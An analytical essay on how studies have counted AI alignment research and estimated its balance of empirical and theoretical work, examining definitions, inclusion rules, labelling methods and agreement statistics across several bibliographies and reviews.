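# Counting the AI alignment literature and its mix of empirical and theoretical work

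## What these studies count and how they sort papers

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, a definition that follows *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field. Some researchers train language models on human judgements of their answers, and some look inside neural networks to learn how they compute, which is called interpretability. Researchers in scalable oversight study how a person could supervise a system that knows more than she does. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents.

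Several groups have counted alignment research published since about 2016 and sorted it by topic, method, institution or venue. Empirical papers base their claims on experiments, measurements or observations, while theoretical papers rely on proof, formal models or conceptual argument. No known count gives yearly figures for both types across the whole field, so anyone who wants to know the balance between them has to piece it together from studies that collected different documents and labelled them by different rules.

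### Alignment and safety

"AI safety" is the more common label, and it can be broader or narrower than alignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what belongs to the field. They defend a broad definition that counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also show that safety researchers often talk as if the field dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, describe alignment as one strand of safety, alongside interpretability and control (methods for constraining a system's harmful behaviour).

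Under other definitions, alignment is broader than safety. The 2023 survey lists four objectives of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a count of conference papers, define safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They put most research on social bias in language models into a separate class, ethics. A paper on making a chatbot less prejudiced could therefore count as alignment research under the survey's definition but fall outside safety under theirs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) denies that alignment is a subset of safety, arguing that a system that does what its makers intended has met a requirement but may still do harm.

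The meaning of "alignment" also varies. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with a person's intentions from alignment with her preferences or with values, and these can differ. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, use the word for the whole field, including AI governance, so their count of "alignment research" includes policy papers that a stricter definition would exclude.

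### Why people count

Riedel and Deibel built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. They did so mainly to help donors compare the organisations that produce this research, but also to provide a base for a living review of the field. They warned that the drawbacks of measuring research by counting papers or citations "are massive". Kirchner and colleagues had newcomers in mind, because young researchers have trouble getting into a field where people share ideas through preprints, forum posts, talks and private notes.

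Funders also have an interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which lists research agendas and the papers under each. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where a discipline's boundary is drawn affects which priorities it sets and whom outsiders treat as its experts.

### Four decisions behind every count

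Counts of the alignment literature depend on where the documents come from. Silva and Oduro took all 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, which excluded work that never passed peer review there. Kirchner and colleagues focused on preprints and the Alignment Forum, a curated online forum that opened in 2018 and carries much alignment research without peer review. The choice of source affects the measured balance of theory and experiment, because Kirchner and colleagues found that the groups of articles they regarded as theoretical tended to appear on the forum and the applied groups on the preprint server. A count of conference papers therefore probably misses more theory than experiment. Arb Research acknowledges a related bias in its own review, which mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that already fits the form of a paper.

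The inclusion rule decides whether a document belongs in the collection (the corpus), and it can be based on motive or on content. Riedel and Deibel used motive, excluding a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. Otherwise, they reasoned, they would have to include every paper on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model), though most are written for other reasons. They admit that guessing at motives is subjective. Silva and Oduro started with content, matching each abstract to a definition, and then asked how central the safety concern was to the paper.

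Riedel and Deibel use "paper" for any written piece of research, including a book, a thesis or a blog post. But they kept web posts out of their main tallies because their coverage of posts was haphazard and a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Counting each as one item would treat them as equal. When two organisations were responsible for a paper, Riedel and Deibel credited each with half.

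The last decision is which labels to use. Riedel and Deibel sorted papers into technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Their technical class includes both experiments on robustness and philosophical work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, so it doesn't show how much of the research is empirical.

### Three ways of labelling

In the oldest method, a person looks at each document and applies written rules, as Riedel and Deibel did. A person can use context missing from the abstract, such as who wrote the paper and why. But this is slow, and with more than 1,500 papers to classify, Riedel and Deibel expected mistakes and asked readers to report them.

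Kirchner and colleagues instead used software to group articles by the similarity of their text. A language model called SPECTER converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divided the articles into five groups by assigning each one to the nearest of five centres. The researchers named the groups afterwards, based on the most prolific authors and recurring words in each. They described three groups (alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance) as theoretical research and two (agent alignment and tool alignment) as applied. These descriptions apply to whole groups, so an experiment grouped with the value-alignment articles is counted as theoretical.

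In the newest studies, a language model reads each paper's title and abstract and answers set questions. Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek models in two passes. The model first put every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It then reread the safety and ethics candidates, rated how central the concern was on a three-point scale, dropped the papers with the lowest rating, and recorded topic, methods and evidence for the rest. Keyword search would do badly because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. But a model applies whatever definition the researchers write into the prompt, and it will miss a proof in the appendix if it reads only the abstract. Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision.

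### Measuring the mistakes

Three figures describe how well a labelling worked. To illustrate them, suppose a corpus holds 100 papers and a careful expert judges that 10 are about safety. A language model selects 12 papers, including 8 of the expert's 10.

Precision is the share of selected papers that are relevant, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the model selected, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. Silva and Oduro set their first pass to favour recall, keeping a paper whenever the model was unsure, because the second pass could remove wrongly included papers but not recover ones the first pass had dropped.

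The model and the expert agree on 94 of the 100 papers, the 8 that both select and the 86 that both reject. That sounds better than it is. A lazy labeller who rejected every paper would agree with the expert 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each says yes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

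The model labels 12% of papers "yes" and the expert labels 10% "yes", so their expected agreement by chance is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. A labeller that answered "no" for every paper would have a kappa of zero.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the judgement of whether the concern was central enough for a paper to stay in. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed. Kappa measures only agreement, so two models that misread the same kind of abstract in the same way will score well.

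### Topic, method and a set of ten papers

A paper's topic does not determine whether its method is empirical or theoretical. A paper on agent foundations may include experiments, such as simulations of the agents it describes. Scalable oversight has a reputation for being practical, but it also includes theoretical work. One of its best-known proposals is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against a rival system while a human judges who won. A paper on debate can test it on real judges, or it can consist entirely of proofs about which questions a limited judge could settle. Counting agent-foundations papers as a stand-in for theoretical work would wrongly include the simulation papers and miss the debate proofs.

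Even with proper method labels, the result depends on how a study labels papers that contain both theorems and experiments. In a hypothetical set of ten papers, five contain only experiments, two contain only theorems, and three contain both. Multi-label coding gives each paper every label that fits, so it counts eight empirical papers and five theoretical ones. Single-label coding gives each paper one label, so the empirical count can be anywhere from five to eight, depending on how the coder classifies the three mixed papers.

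| Rule | Empirical | Theoretical |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-label | 80% | 50% |
| Single label, mixed papers filed under their theorem | 50% | 50% |
| Single label, mixed papers filed under their experiment | 80% | 20% |
| Single label, with a separate class for mixed papers (30%) | 50% | 20% |

The empirical share of the field is 50% or 80%, depending on how papers are sorted, and both figures are valid. The 80% figure comes from a rule that allows a paper to have more than one label. Shares under that rule add up to 130%, so the theoretical share can't be found by subtracting 80% from 100%.

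The labelling method also affects trends. Suppose that a year later the two pure theory papers each include a small experiment and nothing else changes. The multi-label empirical share rises from 80% to 100%, while the theoretical share stays at 50% because the papers keep their theorems. A labeller who sorts papers by their main contribution, and still regards those two as theory, reports no change.

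### How economists and computer scientists did it

Other disciplines have also sorted their papers by method. In *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2012) skimmed the 748 full-length articles that three leading economics journals published in six sample years from 1963 to 2011. He assigned each article to one of five types: theory, theory with simulation, empirical work on borrowed data, empirical work on data the researchers assembled themselves, or experiment. Subject codes were easy to get, he noted, "but subject does not automatically imply method". Pure theory made up 50.7% of the articles in 1963, 57.6% in 1983 and 19.1% in 2011. Giving theory with simulation its own class was sensible because it kept one kind of mixed paper out of the counts for pure theory and empirical work.

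Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Research Evolves*, revisited the question using 134,892 papers from 80 journals and a machine-learning classifier trained on hand-labelled papers. They counted a paper as empirical if it used data to estimate economically meaningful parameters, even if it also discussed methods. They too found a move away from theory, but a more gradual one. The empirical share rose from about 50% in the years to 1995 to a little over 60% by 2015. When they gave more weight to influential journals, it rose from about a third in the early to mid 1980s to more than 55%.

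They also found that the change happened mostly within fields. Microeconomics, where most papers are theoretical, grew into the largest field over the same period. Someone using topic as a proxy for method might well have concluded that economics was becoming more theoretical. This is a good reason to be wary of using the size of agent foundations to measure the size of alignment theory.

Computer science is closer to alignment research, and the papers that are hard to classify there are those that propose new designs. *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science* (Lukowicz, Heinz and colleagues, 1994) sorted 403 articles by their main claims and contributions. It counted propositions and their proofs as formal theory, and observations about existing designs, systems or theories as empirical work. If an article's main contribution was a new system, technique or model whose properties could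 not be proved formally, it went under "design and modeling", whether or not it had been tested. Most articles fell into this category. Although the rules were explicit and the researchers did the labelling themselves, 93 of 468 paired classifications (about 20%) differed. Roughly a quarter of those disagreements were over whether an article was theory or a design without any evaluation.

In *Empirical evaluation in Computer Science research published by ACM*, Wainer and colleagues (2009) sorted 147 papers from 2005 into the same categories and found 4% theory, 17% empirical work, 4.7% hypothesis testing and 70% design and modeling. A third of the design papers had no evaluation. The claims in the other two thirds rest partly on tests, and counting those papers and the hypothesis-testing papers as empirical raises the empirical share from 17% to about 69%. A paper that proposes a new way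 of training a language model and reports benchmark scores for it is a design paper by the 1994 rule, but an empirical one by the definition at the start of this section.

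## A hand-built list of safety papers, 2016 to 2020

In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI). The database was a side project. Riedel worked for free and paid Deibel $20 an hour from his own money, according to his account in *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a test of how well language models sort text. Neither had technical expertise in the field, and Riedel has called himself a layman.

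### What the database covers

Riedel and Deibel picked 17 organisations that focus at least partly on TAI safety and asked them what their people had written. Almost all replied. Two of the 17 are AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. The others include university centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for agent foundations. In general, a paper counted towards an organisation if its authors gave the organisation as an affiliation or thanked it for funding.

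For these 17, they tried to find every traditionally formatted item from 2016 onwards, including journal articles, conference papers, books, theses, white papers and preprints, but not blog posts. They ended up with about 360 items, and most of their analysis uses only these.

The list has another 570 or so items outside this core, but its coverage there is patchy. Riedel later put the number of web items at 358, almost half of them from three forums (106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum). That leaves only about 210 traditional papers, which were either published before 2016 or came from outside the 17 organisations.

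They found outside papers mostly in the reference lists of review articles. When a commenter suggested following citation trails and checking researchers' web pages, Riedel replied that they had tried both and found too few new papers per hour of work. So a doctoral student with no tie to any of the 17 could easily be missing from the list, however relevant her work.

### Judging papers by motive

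To qualify for the list, a paper had to be motivated by concern about TAI, have real content on safety and not just on making AI more capable, be written for researchers, and meet a low standard of seriousness. It did not have to be peer reviewed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* qualified because it contains substantial research, although it sold widely. Articles on self-driving cars generally did not qualify.

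The test of motive excludes papers that their authors would probably have written anyway. Riedel and Deibel used it to keep the list manageable. Including only papers that mention TAI would have been simpler, but some researchers work in places where talking about TAI would seem odd, and Riedel and Deibel wanted to find and support them.

Riedel later explained that by "motivated" he meant that the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not that the authors were altruistic. This is a rather different test from the written one, since a topic can be promising even if people would have studied it for other reasons.

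Some of the decisions are easy to follow. Among the labelled examples that Alex and colleagues published under the name *TAI safety research*, a report on making an AI system indifferent to its own destruction is included, while a *New York Times* article about safety researchers and a paper on training agents more efficiently from images are excluded. Others are puzzling, such as the inclusion of a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Bostrom that estimates how often events such as the creation of a microscopic black hole might destroy the Earth. Its abstract doesn't mention AI, so including it looks like one of the mistakes Riedel said they had "undoubtedly" made.

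Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that the list favoured people at well-known organisations. He compared two papers from the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The list included AugMix, which had DeepMind co-authors, but not a paper on common image corruptions, which had none and had four times as many citations. He also noted that the list included DeepMind's work on verification (proving that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer) but not the earlier papers by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that some of this work built on. He suggested that someone who has to guess at motives may end up relying on the organisation's name.

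Riedel agreed this could happen, but he would have fixed the inconsistency by dropping most of the DeepMind papers in question, not by adding more from elsewhere. Steinhardt thought most of the included papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail a strict version of the test, because similar work would have appeared without any concern about TAI. If he is right, the count of technical papers depends heavily on how strictly one applies the test, since CHAI and DeepMind were two of the four largest contributors.

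The rule probably also favors theoretical papers over experiments. Riedel found it much easier to see a link to TAI when researchers explained it, as he expected MIRI's to do. Theoretical work on agent foundations usually includes such an explanation, while robustness experiments often don't. Those experiments also have obvious uses in ordinary products, so judging strictly by motive would exclude more of them than theoretical papers. Riedel and Deibel didn't label papers by method, so we can't tell from their data how large this effect is.

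Alex and colleagues, whose co-authors included Riedel, tested whether other people could apply the rule. They gave crowd workers the written criteria and 50 labelled examples, then asked them to classify 100 further items, taking the most common answer among five workers for each. They gave the language model GPT-3 the same task, with a shortened version of the instructions and as many examples as its prompt could usefully hold. They scored both by F1, which combines precision and recall:

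F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the 67% precision and 80% recall of the earlier example, F1 would be 0.73. Alex and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the "safety" and "not safety" labels and averaged the two. The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3 scored 0.656, but the human score is based on only 100 items, so the gap is too small to mean much. Always choosing the more common label would score 0.344, which implies that about 52% of the items had that label. With such an even split, flipping a coin would score about 0.5, so the crowd workers did only a little better than chance.

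Two specialists might disagree less often, because the crowd workers knew little about AI safety and GPT-3 is a weak model by current standards. But the written criteria and 50 examples were clearly not enough for an outsider to reproduce the list. Riedel and Deibel reported no agreement figure of their own, such as a kappa.

### Why "technical" does not mean "empirical"

Riedel and Deibel's two classes, technical and meta safety, sort papers by subject rather than method. Under their definitions, technical safety includes both a mathematical paper on how an agent can trust the reasoning of its smarter successor and a paper that tests penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds. A survey of when AI researchers expect human-level AI is empirical but belongs to meta safety because it is about forecasting.

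The list's compilers classed philosophy about how to build an AI system as technical and philosophy about how society ought to deploy one as meta. A rise in the technical share could therefore come from more experiments, more decision theory or both. The compilers excluded philosophy narrowly about the moral worth of animals, though they accepted that an AI system with bad goals regarding animals would be a safety risk.

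They hoped to add finer categories later, such as philosophy, governance, transparency and alignment. But these are also mostly topics, so adding them would not have given a count of papers by method.

### The fall in technical papers in 2020

The most surprising result was a fall in the number of technical safety papers from 2019 to 2020, but counting different items changes the size of the fall and can eliminate it.

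| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Total with web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel saw the fall at many of the organisations, including the four largest contributors of technical papers (CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI), but they saw no fall in meta safety. They could not explain the difference, which made them reluctant to compare the output of individual organisations over time.

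One of their candidate explanations makes the fall in 2020 harder to explain. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020, when it was published. Suppose that researchers write 60 papers a year, and that 20 of each year's papers come out in a journal the following year. At the end of 2020, the 2019 total is 60, because 20 papers have moved out of that year and 20 have moved in from 2018. The 2020 total is 80, because 20 papers have moved in and none have moved out yet, so constant output looks like growth of a third. Re-dating should therefore have raised the 2020 figure, and the fall in new work may have been larger than the table suggests.

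Late discovery has the opposite effect. An organisation can list only the papers its researchers have told it about, and a review article can't cite work that came out after it. The database also came out before the end of 2020. Riedel and Deibel thought the effect might be large, but late discovery ought to have reduced the count of meta papers too.

The totals in the table also count against late discovery as an explanation for the fall. Subtracting the first row from the second shows that technical papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel found many of these through review articles, so late discovery should have lowered their count substantially. Still, Kirchner and colleagues later traced a similar fall in their own data to missing papers, so late discovery shouldn't be ruled out. The best test would be to collect the 2020 papers again a few years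 later under the same rules. But the data still ended in December 2020 when a search tool for it launched in August 2021, and no one answered a reader's question about further updates.

The number of meta safety conference papers went up that year, which is evidence against the pandemic having disrupted conferences in general. The pandemic could still explain the missing technical papers, most of which were conference papers, if it affected technical researchers more.

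Researchers may also have moved to other organisations or started to publish more of their work as blog posts. The rise from 19 to 32 papers fits the first explanation, and the growth in web content fits the second. Web items more than doubled, from 33 to 79, if the totals in the last row cover all organisations, which Riedel and Deibel don't make explicit. But the database's coverage is worst in these areas, so both increases could reflect where Riedel and Deibel looked. They concluded that they had no strong evidence for any of these explanations.

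By 2020, MIRI no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only items for that year were preprints from several years earlier that had since reached publication. This policy can't explain a fall that also occurred at CHAI and DeepMind. But MIRI did a lot of theoretical work, so any count of published papers, however thorough, probably understates how much theory researchers were doing at the time.

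### The Larks reviews

The other hand-made record of these years is a series of long reviews by a forum author who posts as Larks. It began with the *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* and continued every year until 2021. A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, refers to "the late Larks reviews".

Larks wrote for donors and tried to judge what each organisation had produced relative to its budget. The 2020 and 2021 reviews cover the organisations in turn, describe their finances where possible and summarise selected papers, often with a frank opinion. The summaries usually end with a tag such as "Forecasting" or "ValueLearning". They are more informative than a bibliography because readers can often tell from them whether a paper contains a proof, an experiment or a survey.

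But the reviews don't count papers by method. The tags are mostly topics, and Larks said they were chosen informally. In 2020 the tag for reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), which sounds experimental, went to a proof by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy must also fall into every trap in its environment. The value-learning tag covered both a 2020 paper that proved two desirable properties of learning agents to be broadly the same and a 2021 paper that scored the ethics of actions in text-based games and used the scores to steer an agent. The tags also changed from year to year. Only 9 of the 19 tags used in 2020 were on the list of 21 for 2021, although some of the new tags were new names for old topics.

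Someone could use the summaries to label the papers by method, but the result would describe only the papers Larks chose to discuss, which were not a representative sample. CHAI produced so much that Larks covered only the pieces that seemed most interesting, whereas an organisation with a single report would have all its output covered. Shares calculated from the reviews would therefore give too much weight to small organisations and to whatever Larks found interesting at the large ones.

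The reviews are also a poor independent check on the database, because Riedel and Deibel took papers from them and thanked Larks for feedback, and Larks used the database when writing the 2020 review. Late discovery affected the reviews too. The 2020 review includes a paper on AI debate from the very end of 2019 that Larks had missed the year before.

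## Preprints and forum posts grouped by their text, to 2022

Riedel and Deibel kept blog posts out of their main tallies. Kirchner and colleagues included forum posts, which outnumber papers by three to one in their June 2022 analysis. They compiled their dataset during the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects. It contained 23 books, 1,326 blog articles, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews and much else, but they analysed only 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use. Both sources were formatted consistently enough for software to process.

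The researchers thought that dropping the rest would do little harm, because people often repost or announce blog articles and reports on the forum. This argument is weaker for AI governance, where institutes often publish their own researchers' reports. The researchers analysed none of the 323 articles in the dataset that were available only as PDF files.

The researchers also used different rules to select preprints and forum posts. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), the forum post that accompanied their paper, they started the preprint collection from Riedel and Deibel's database. (They date their copy to early 2020, which is probably a slip, since the database came out that December.) They then added papers from a newsletter, two other bibliographies (one was the 2021 Larks review) and their own reading. They were "very conservative"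 at this stage because they wanted as few irrelevant papers as possible. From the forum, they took every post up to 21 March 2022 except event announcements. So only preprints had to look like alignment research to the person checking them, which partly explains the ratio of three to one.

### How the grouping works

The researchers used a language model called SPECTER to turn each article into 768 numbers. Its makers trained it on citations between scientific papers, so papers likely to cite each other get similar numbers. SPECTER takes a title and an abstract as input, but forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

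The clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with provisional centres and assigns every article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its articles and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers had to choose the number of groups. Adding groups always reduces the distance between articles and their nearest centre, so they plotted that distance against the number of groups and picked five, where the curve starts to flatten. They admit that this choice is partly subjective.

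They also drew the articles on a flat map with a program called UMAP, which is designed to place articles with similar numbers close together. The map is only for viewing. One of the researchers told a reader of the forum post that k-means had used all 768 numbers. The reader had thought it ran on the map, which would have discarded a lot of information. The groups overlap slightly on the map, which couldn't happen if k-means had drawn its boundaries there.

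The researchers' names for the groups vary within the paper. In an appendix, agent alignment appears as "reinforcement learning", alignment foundations as "agent foundations" and tool alignment as "language modeling".

| Group | What it covers | Items | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | Theoretical |
| Value alignment | Working out human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them | 670 | 21% | Theoretical |
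| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | Applied |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 | 18% | Applied |
| AI governance | Politics, economics, military questions and ethics | 383 | 12% | Theoretical |

The three groups that Kirchner and colleagues describe as theoretical contain 2,041 of the 3,201 items, or 64%. They don't give this percentage, but it follows from their group sizes.

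### A total that does not match

The group sizes add up to 356 more items than the 2,845 posts and preprints that the researchers say they analysed, and they don't explain the difference. It can't be accounted for by their having collected the forum twice, in March 2022 for the analysis and in June for the public dataset. If the group sizes come from the March collection, they should be smaller than the June totals, but they are larger. If they come from the June collection, the eleven weeks in between would have added only about 90 items, since the forum and arXiv together were producing a little over 400 a year.

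Another possibility is that duplicates made the group sizes too large. One of the researchers mentioned in the comments that their spreadsheet of preprints contained duplicates, which they removed when they extracted the text. Some may have stayed in for the grouping, but this is a guess.

Theory is in the majority despite the mismatch, at least by these labels. Removing the 356 extra items would lower the theoretical share to 59% if they were all in the theoretical groups, or raise it to 72% if they were all in the applied groups.

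### Why 64% is not the share of theoretical papers

The labels describe what the articles are about, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles with similar text need not share a method. Their description of value alignment includes designing methods that stop AI systems from acting against people's preferences, and a researcher who designs such a method will often test it. Cohen and Hutter's proof about agents that must fall into every trap, which Larks tagged as reinforcement learning, would probably be grouped under agent alignment, and so counted as applied research, because it often uses words like "agent" and "environment".

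Governance fits the division between empirical and theoretical work least well. A history of arms control or a survey of public attitudes to AI relies on evidence but would count as theoretical here. Excluding governance from the total gives a theoretical share of 59%.

The label "theory" fits the alignment foundations group best. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his time reading maths books and trying to prove theorems, and that it has never occurred to him that he needs an experiment. He can't experiment on the powerful agents he wants to understand because they don't exist yet. If we count only this group as theory, the share is 31%, less than half the headline figure.

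### Posts and papers

The theoretical groups tend to appear on the forum and the applied ones on arXiv, which fits with how people use the two. A forum post is a quick way to share an argument, and a theorist can get comments there on a half-finished proof without submitting to a conference. Agent foundations barely appears at the conferences that Silva and Oduro counted.

However, the finding may be partly circular. The researchers acknowledge that formatting differences between posts and preprints bias the numbers SPECTER produces. An abstract summarises a result in a set style, whereas a post might open with a story or a reply to someone else. If SPECTER's numbers reflect style, k-means will tend to separate posts from papers whatever their subject, and some groups will then look like forum groups. Style can't explain everything, because the recurring words in each group match its supposed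 subject and the map shows a gradual transition from posts to preprints. But I expect the contrast between the two sources would be somewhat weaker if every post had a proper abstract.

The 64% theoretical share also depends on giving a post the same weight as a preprint. Almost all posts had fewer than five authors, while some preprints had more than 60. This difference is slightly exaggerated because most forum users couldn't list a co-author until 2019. The researchers plot how each group divides between posts and preprints but give no figures. If, for illustration, 80% of the 2,138 posts and 20% of the 707 preprints are theoretical, the overall theoretical share is 65%, close to the reported one. It falls to 43% if a post counts as a fifth of a preprint, and to 34% if it counts as a tenth. Nobody has measured how much research goes into a typical post, so it's hard to say which weighting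 is most accurate.

Equal weighting also gives a few prolific people a lot of influence. Stuart Armstrong, long a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote 154 of the items in alignment foundations, 54 in value alignment and 9 in governance. That is more than a tenth of everything in the theoretical groups. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations account for up to 45% of its items, against 13% for the top five in tool alignment. (The true figures are lower if they wrote some of these together.)

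Kirchner and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average gap in output between two researchers, divided by twice the average output, so it is zero when everyone writes the same amount and approaches one when a single person writes everything. Alignment foundations had the highest value of the five groups. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview*, they call this research insular and poorly integrated with applied work. If Armstrong had written fewer and longer posts, the theoretical share would have been lower for the same amount of theory.

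### The drop in preprints after 2019

Posts and preprints together rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. Some of this growth came from the forum opening in 2018. Preprints fell sharply after 2019, but the researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers, because most of the bibliographies they used dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them. They had also started from Riedel and Deibel's list, so the drop in preprints does not independently confirm the fall in technical papers that Riedel and Deibel saw in 2020.

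To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell alignment preprints from other AI research. The positive examples were their 707 preprints, and the negative examples were 1,679 preprints that those papers cited but that weren't on the list. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that takes the 768 numbers for an article and returns a score between 0% and 100%. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%.

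On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that if one alignment preprint and one cited preprint are picked at random, the classifier gives the alignment preprint the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect classifier 100%. The classifier makes a lot of mistakes, ranking one pair in four the wrong way round, although the researchers call its performance good.

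The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment research. The original list was also conservative, so some of the "negative" examples may have belonged on it. The classifier did much better on 1,000 quantum physics papers, which it reliably rejected, but those are easy to distinguish from alignment research.

The researchers then scored every paper in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, and kept those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff after looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming some of the papers, and it is unrelated to the AUC of 0.75. A paper that scores above the cutoff doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of being about alignment, because alignment papers made up about 30% of the classifier's training examples but are surely a much smaller share of cs.AI.

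In a hypothetical set of 10,000 papers, 200 are about alignment. If 40% of the alignment papers and 5% of the others score above the cutoff, the classifier selects 80 alignment papers and 490 others, so its precision is only 14%. Kirchner and colleagues report neither precision nor recall at their cutoff, so the real precision could be much higher or somewhat lower.

The search found 4,621 papers, over six times as many as the original list. With these included, the drop disappeared, and preprints increased about as fast as forum posts. The out-of-date bibliographies are good evidence that the drop was an artefact. The rapid growth that replaced it is less certain, because cs.AI was growing quickly, so a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed share of its papers would have added more of them each year. The search would also have missed any alignment papers listed only in other sections,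 such as machine learning and language.

The group sizes don't include the new papers. The researchers redrew the map with the additions and found that the five groups still occupied distinct regions, but they didn't run k-means again. One of them acknowledged that doing so might change the groups slightly. The effect on the theoretical share could be much larger. If a fifth of the added papers were theoretical, the share would fall from 64% to 38%, and if half were, it would fall to 56%. It would stay at 64% only if the added preprints were as theoretical as the original mix of mostly forum posts, which is unlikely because the researchers found that arXiv leans towards applied work. These estimates are uncertain because an unknown number of the 4,621 papers aren't about alignment.

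The additions also appeared to fill some of the gap on the map between alignment foundations and agent alignment. So the two may have looked further apart than they were because the original list lacked the papers between them.

### Later counts that include the forum

The annual shallow reviews, which began in 2023, are the nearest thing to a newer count. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research went through every post on the Alignment Forum, every LessWrong post about AI, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. A language model filtered more than 3,000 candidate links and suggested a research agenda for each, but it systematically missed things, and the reviewers went through the filtered links by hand.

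The review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers say that they "looked harder and the field has grown", and they estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase would come from looking harder.

The links are sorted by research agenda. One top-level section, "Theory", has nine agendas with 65 entries in total.

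| Agenda under "Theory" | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions (how different minds arrive at the same concepts) | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions of how powerful AI systems will act) | 10 |
| Other work on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces (describing goals independently of hardware) | 7 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment) | 6 |
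| Heuristic explanations (formal accounts of what a neural network does) | 5 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety process works given enough resources) | 4 |
| Tiling agents (self-modification that preserves an agent's goals) | 4 |

That is about 8% of the links. By comparison, Arb Research list 183 entries across 12 agendas on the review's website in the section on evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do. The staffing estimates also suggest that theory is a small area. Estimates are available for eight theory agendas and add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, though some people may be counted more than once. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on improving models' behaviour through training, mostly at AI companies.

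The 8% is again a count by topic, so it includes some work that isn't theoretical and misses some that is. One entry under natural abstractions, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, draws heavily on measurements of how similarly different neural networks represent the same data. Another entry in the section is a retrospective on a fellowship. A paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving that uses proofs to support a new form of debate is listed elsewhere, in a section on getting AI to solve alignment. A separate agenda, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", has 12 entries. Adding these would raise the share to about 10%, but they include experiments in which language models compete for an audience.

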